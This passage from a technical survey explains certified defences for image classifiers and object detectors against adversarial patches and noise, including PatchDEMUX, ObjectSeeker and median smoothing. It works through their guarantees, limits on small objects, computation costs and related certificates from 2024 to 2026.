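certified precision = 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5

certified recall = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

The certificate guarantees 77 of 80 answers, but precision is only 0.5, because two possible false labels weigh heavily against two true ones.

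These bounds assume that the attacker can exploit every weak label at once. A single patch can be in only one place, so Jacob and colleagues also record the mask positions where each label is vulnerable. If a patch could add "bicycle" only from the bottom left corner and "bus" only from the top right, it could not add both. The example then has at most one false positive, and certified precision rises to 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. Recall stays the same, because only one present label was vulnerable.

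The worst patch position for false negatives may differ from the worst one for false positives. The main results combine both worst cases, even though a single patch may not be able to cause both, so they are slightly pessimistic.

The table gives average precision for a vision transformer classifier with a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Setting | COCO 2014 | VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean images | 91.1 | 96.1 |
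| Defended, clean images | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| Certified, all weak labels at once | 41.8 | 54.9 |
| Certified, single patch | 44.9 | 56.0 |

On COCO, the defence lowered the score on clean images by about 6 points, and the certificate guarantees roughly half of the remaining score. At a certified recall of 50%, certified precision was 56%. Jacob and colleagues compute average precision only over recalls of 25% and above, which leaves out the range where precision is highest, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in other papers. If certified precision stayed at 95.7%, its value at 25% recall, throughout the omitted range, the usual average would be about 58 instead of 44.9.

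The guarantee becomes much weaker as the patch grows. The next table uses a version of the classifier that had no extra training on masked images, so its scores at 2% are lower.

| Patch, share of the image | Defended, clean images | Certified, single patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7 | 51.2 |
| 2% | 83.8 | 38.0 |
| 8% | 80.1 | 19.7 |
| 32% | 70.0 | 6.2 |

The defender has to choose in advance the largest patch size the masks allow for, and the certificate does not apply to larger patches.

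### ObjectSeeker: patches that hide objects

ObjectSeeker protects a detector against a patch that makes it miss an object, and its masks do not depend on the size or shape of the patch.

1. Draw evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image.
2. For each line, mask everything on one side and run the detector on the rest, then do the same for the other side.
3. Run the detector on the complete image as well.
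4. Discard a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the complete image covers more than a share τ of it.
5. Group the remaining boxes that overlap, merge each group into one box, and add these to the boxes from the complete image.

If a line passes beside the patch, one of its two masks removes the patch completely. The detector may then recognise the object from the part that remains visible.

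An attacker who knows the defence could place a false box so that step 4 discards the useful one. The certificate allows for this, because a box that covers most of the useful one must also cover part of the object. *ObjectSeeker* proves that the final output contains a box of the right class covering more than a share T of the object if

(|b| · τ − |b outside the object|) / |object| > T

where b is a box found on a masked image without the patch, and the bars denote areas. Suppose the dog's true box has 10,000 pixels, the detector finds a box of 6,000 pixels entirely inside it, and τ is 0.6. The guaranteed share is 3,600 / 10,000 = 0.36. If 1,000 of the 6,000 pixels lie outside the dog's box, it falls to 0.26. The tester repeats this for every position of the patch and counts the object as certified only if the condition holds for all of them.

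*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), an earlier defence, certified about 30% of the objects in VOC and 10% of those in COCO, even when the patch covered only 1% of the image and was far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* reports certified recall two to six times as high, a gain of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, with a loss of about 1% on clean images. Its experiments used YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone on VOC, COCO and KITTI.

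The guarantee leaves several kinds of damage open:

- It covers hiding attacks only, so a patch can still add false boxes.
- The main certificate covers a single patch, and it cannot help if the patch covers the whole object.
- The box only has to cover part of the object and may be far too large. A box labelled "dog" that fills the entire photograph would satisfy the condition for every dog in it.
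- One box can count for several objects. If two people stand close together, a single box around both satisfies the condition for each of them, although the detector reports one person.

Crowded photographs make the last weakness more likely. A tester who needs separate boxes should add a condition on IoU or on the number of boxes.

### Small objects

All these certificates protect large objects better than small ones. In median smoothing, an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU more for a small box. If the median box fits a square object perfectly and each edge can move inwards by the same distance, the IoU stays above 0.5 only while that distance is below about 15% of the object's width. The limit is about 15 pixels for an object 100 pixels wide, but only about 4 for one 30 pixels wide.

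In PatchDEMUX, a mask can hide a small object completely. On an input of 384 by 384 pixels, a square patch covering 2% of the image is about 54 pixels wide. Each mask must be about 109 pixels wide for six masks in each direction to cover every possible patch position. In a photograph that was 640 by 480 pixels before resizing, such a mask hides an area of about 182 by 136 pixels. If an object fits inside this area, the classifier has to recognise the label from context or from another object of the same class. Otherwise, the label cannot be certified. Jacob and colleagues give small objects as a reason for the gap between clean and certified scores on COCO.

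ObjectSeeker needs a line between the patch and some visible part of the object. A square patch covering 1% of a 640 by 480 photograph is 55 pixels wide. In the middle of a dog 100 pixels wide, it leaves strips of about 22 pixels on either side. Ten vertical lines are 58 pixels apart, so all of them may miss both strips. More lines would help, but each one adds two more runs of the detector.

### The cost in computation

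MultiGuard ran the classifier on 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and median smoothing ran the detector on 2,000. Testing median smoothing on 5,000 COCO images therefore took 10 million detector runs. Both methods need the noisy copies for every prediction, so a deployed system would also have to run its model many times for each photograph.

To certify one image with 36 masks, PatchDEMUX runs the classifier on 666 combinations of one or two masks. Each run scores all labels, so PatchDEMUX can reuse the runs for 80 labels instead of needing 80 times as many. Inference was still slow, with a median time of 5.7 seconds per image against 0.03 seconds without the defence. With 16 masks it took 1.9 seconds, and average precision was at most 2 points lower. ObjectSeeker runs the detector once on the original image and once on each masked image, which makes 41 runs with ten lines in each direction.

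### What an L2 radius means on a large image

An L2 radius of 0.36 is tiny for a photograph. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by √3 ≈ 1.73, well outside the certified radius. If each changed color value moves by one step of 1/255, the radius covers changes to about 8,400 values, or 1.5% of those in a VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels.

The table converts the radius to a change per value, using the rule from the section on image sizes.

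| Input size | Change per value for a radius of 0.36 | L2 norm of a change of 8/255 to every value |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.24/255 | 12 |
| 416 × 416 | 0.13/255 | 23 |
| 1067 × 800 | 0.06/255 | 50 |

Keeping the same protection per value on a larger image therefore takes a larger radius and proportionally stronger noise. This may be feasible if the larger image really shows finer detail. Shrinking an image to half its height and width averages four values into one, which halves the noise, so the objects remain recognisable under stronger noise. Enlarging a small photograph adds no detail, but independent noise on the extra pixels averages out in the same way. Enlarging an attacker's file gives no real advantage, however, because it also enlarges the attacker's L2 perturbation.

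The tester can avoid this problem by adding the noise to the original photograph before resizing. Smoothing treats everything after the noise, including the resize, as a black box, so the radius applies directly to the file an attacker can change. A patch certificate needs no such conversion if the patch size is stated as a share of the image and the software resizes the whole image without cropping.

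### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Apart from PatchDEMUX, much of the newer work improves certificates for single-label classifiers, and some of it could lower the costs described above.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a tighter radius from the classifier's Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast its output can change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports computing certificates almost ten times faster. It calculates the effect of the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the image, which reduces the need for sampling. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its certified accuracy was 82.0% at an L1 radius of 1 (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method. Before relying on the gain, a tester should check how the guarantee allows for any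 difference between the linear approximation and the real network. The speed-up would carry over to MultiGuard, which needs a probability for every label, only if the approximation gave valid bounds on all of them.

PatchCleanser remains a useful reference point for defending against patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that it reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* uses one round of masks instead of two, so its computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of masks. PatchDEMUX accepts any certified single-label defence, so CertMask is a natural replacement for PatchCleanser to test there.

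In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove a different guarantee, that the system raises an alarm whenever a patch on a certified image causes harm. Their method, HiCert, also covers images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, which matters for cluttered photographs. If HiCert were applied to each label separately, its false alarms could add up over 80 labels, as SCEME's do over the regions of an image.

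Patch certificates such as PatchDEMUX's start from a clean image with known labels. They measure a defence on a test set, but an operator can't use them to check whether the answer for an incoming photograph is safe, because that photograph may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) certifies images that already contain one.

There has been less progress towards a general certificate for detectors. *COMMIT* (2024) applies median smoothing to three-dimensional boxes from systems that combine several sensors, and computes a lower bound on their IoU. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses no random sampling. It passes a range of possible pixel values through the network and the IoU formula to bound how far a box can shift. It does this for a single box around a runway, and leaves non-maximum suppression (NMS) and detectors such as YOLO to future work. A proof for a cluttered photograph would have to cover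 many boxes at once, as well as the NMS step that chooses between them.
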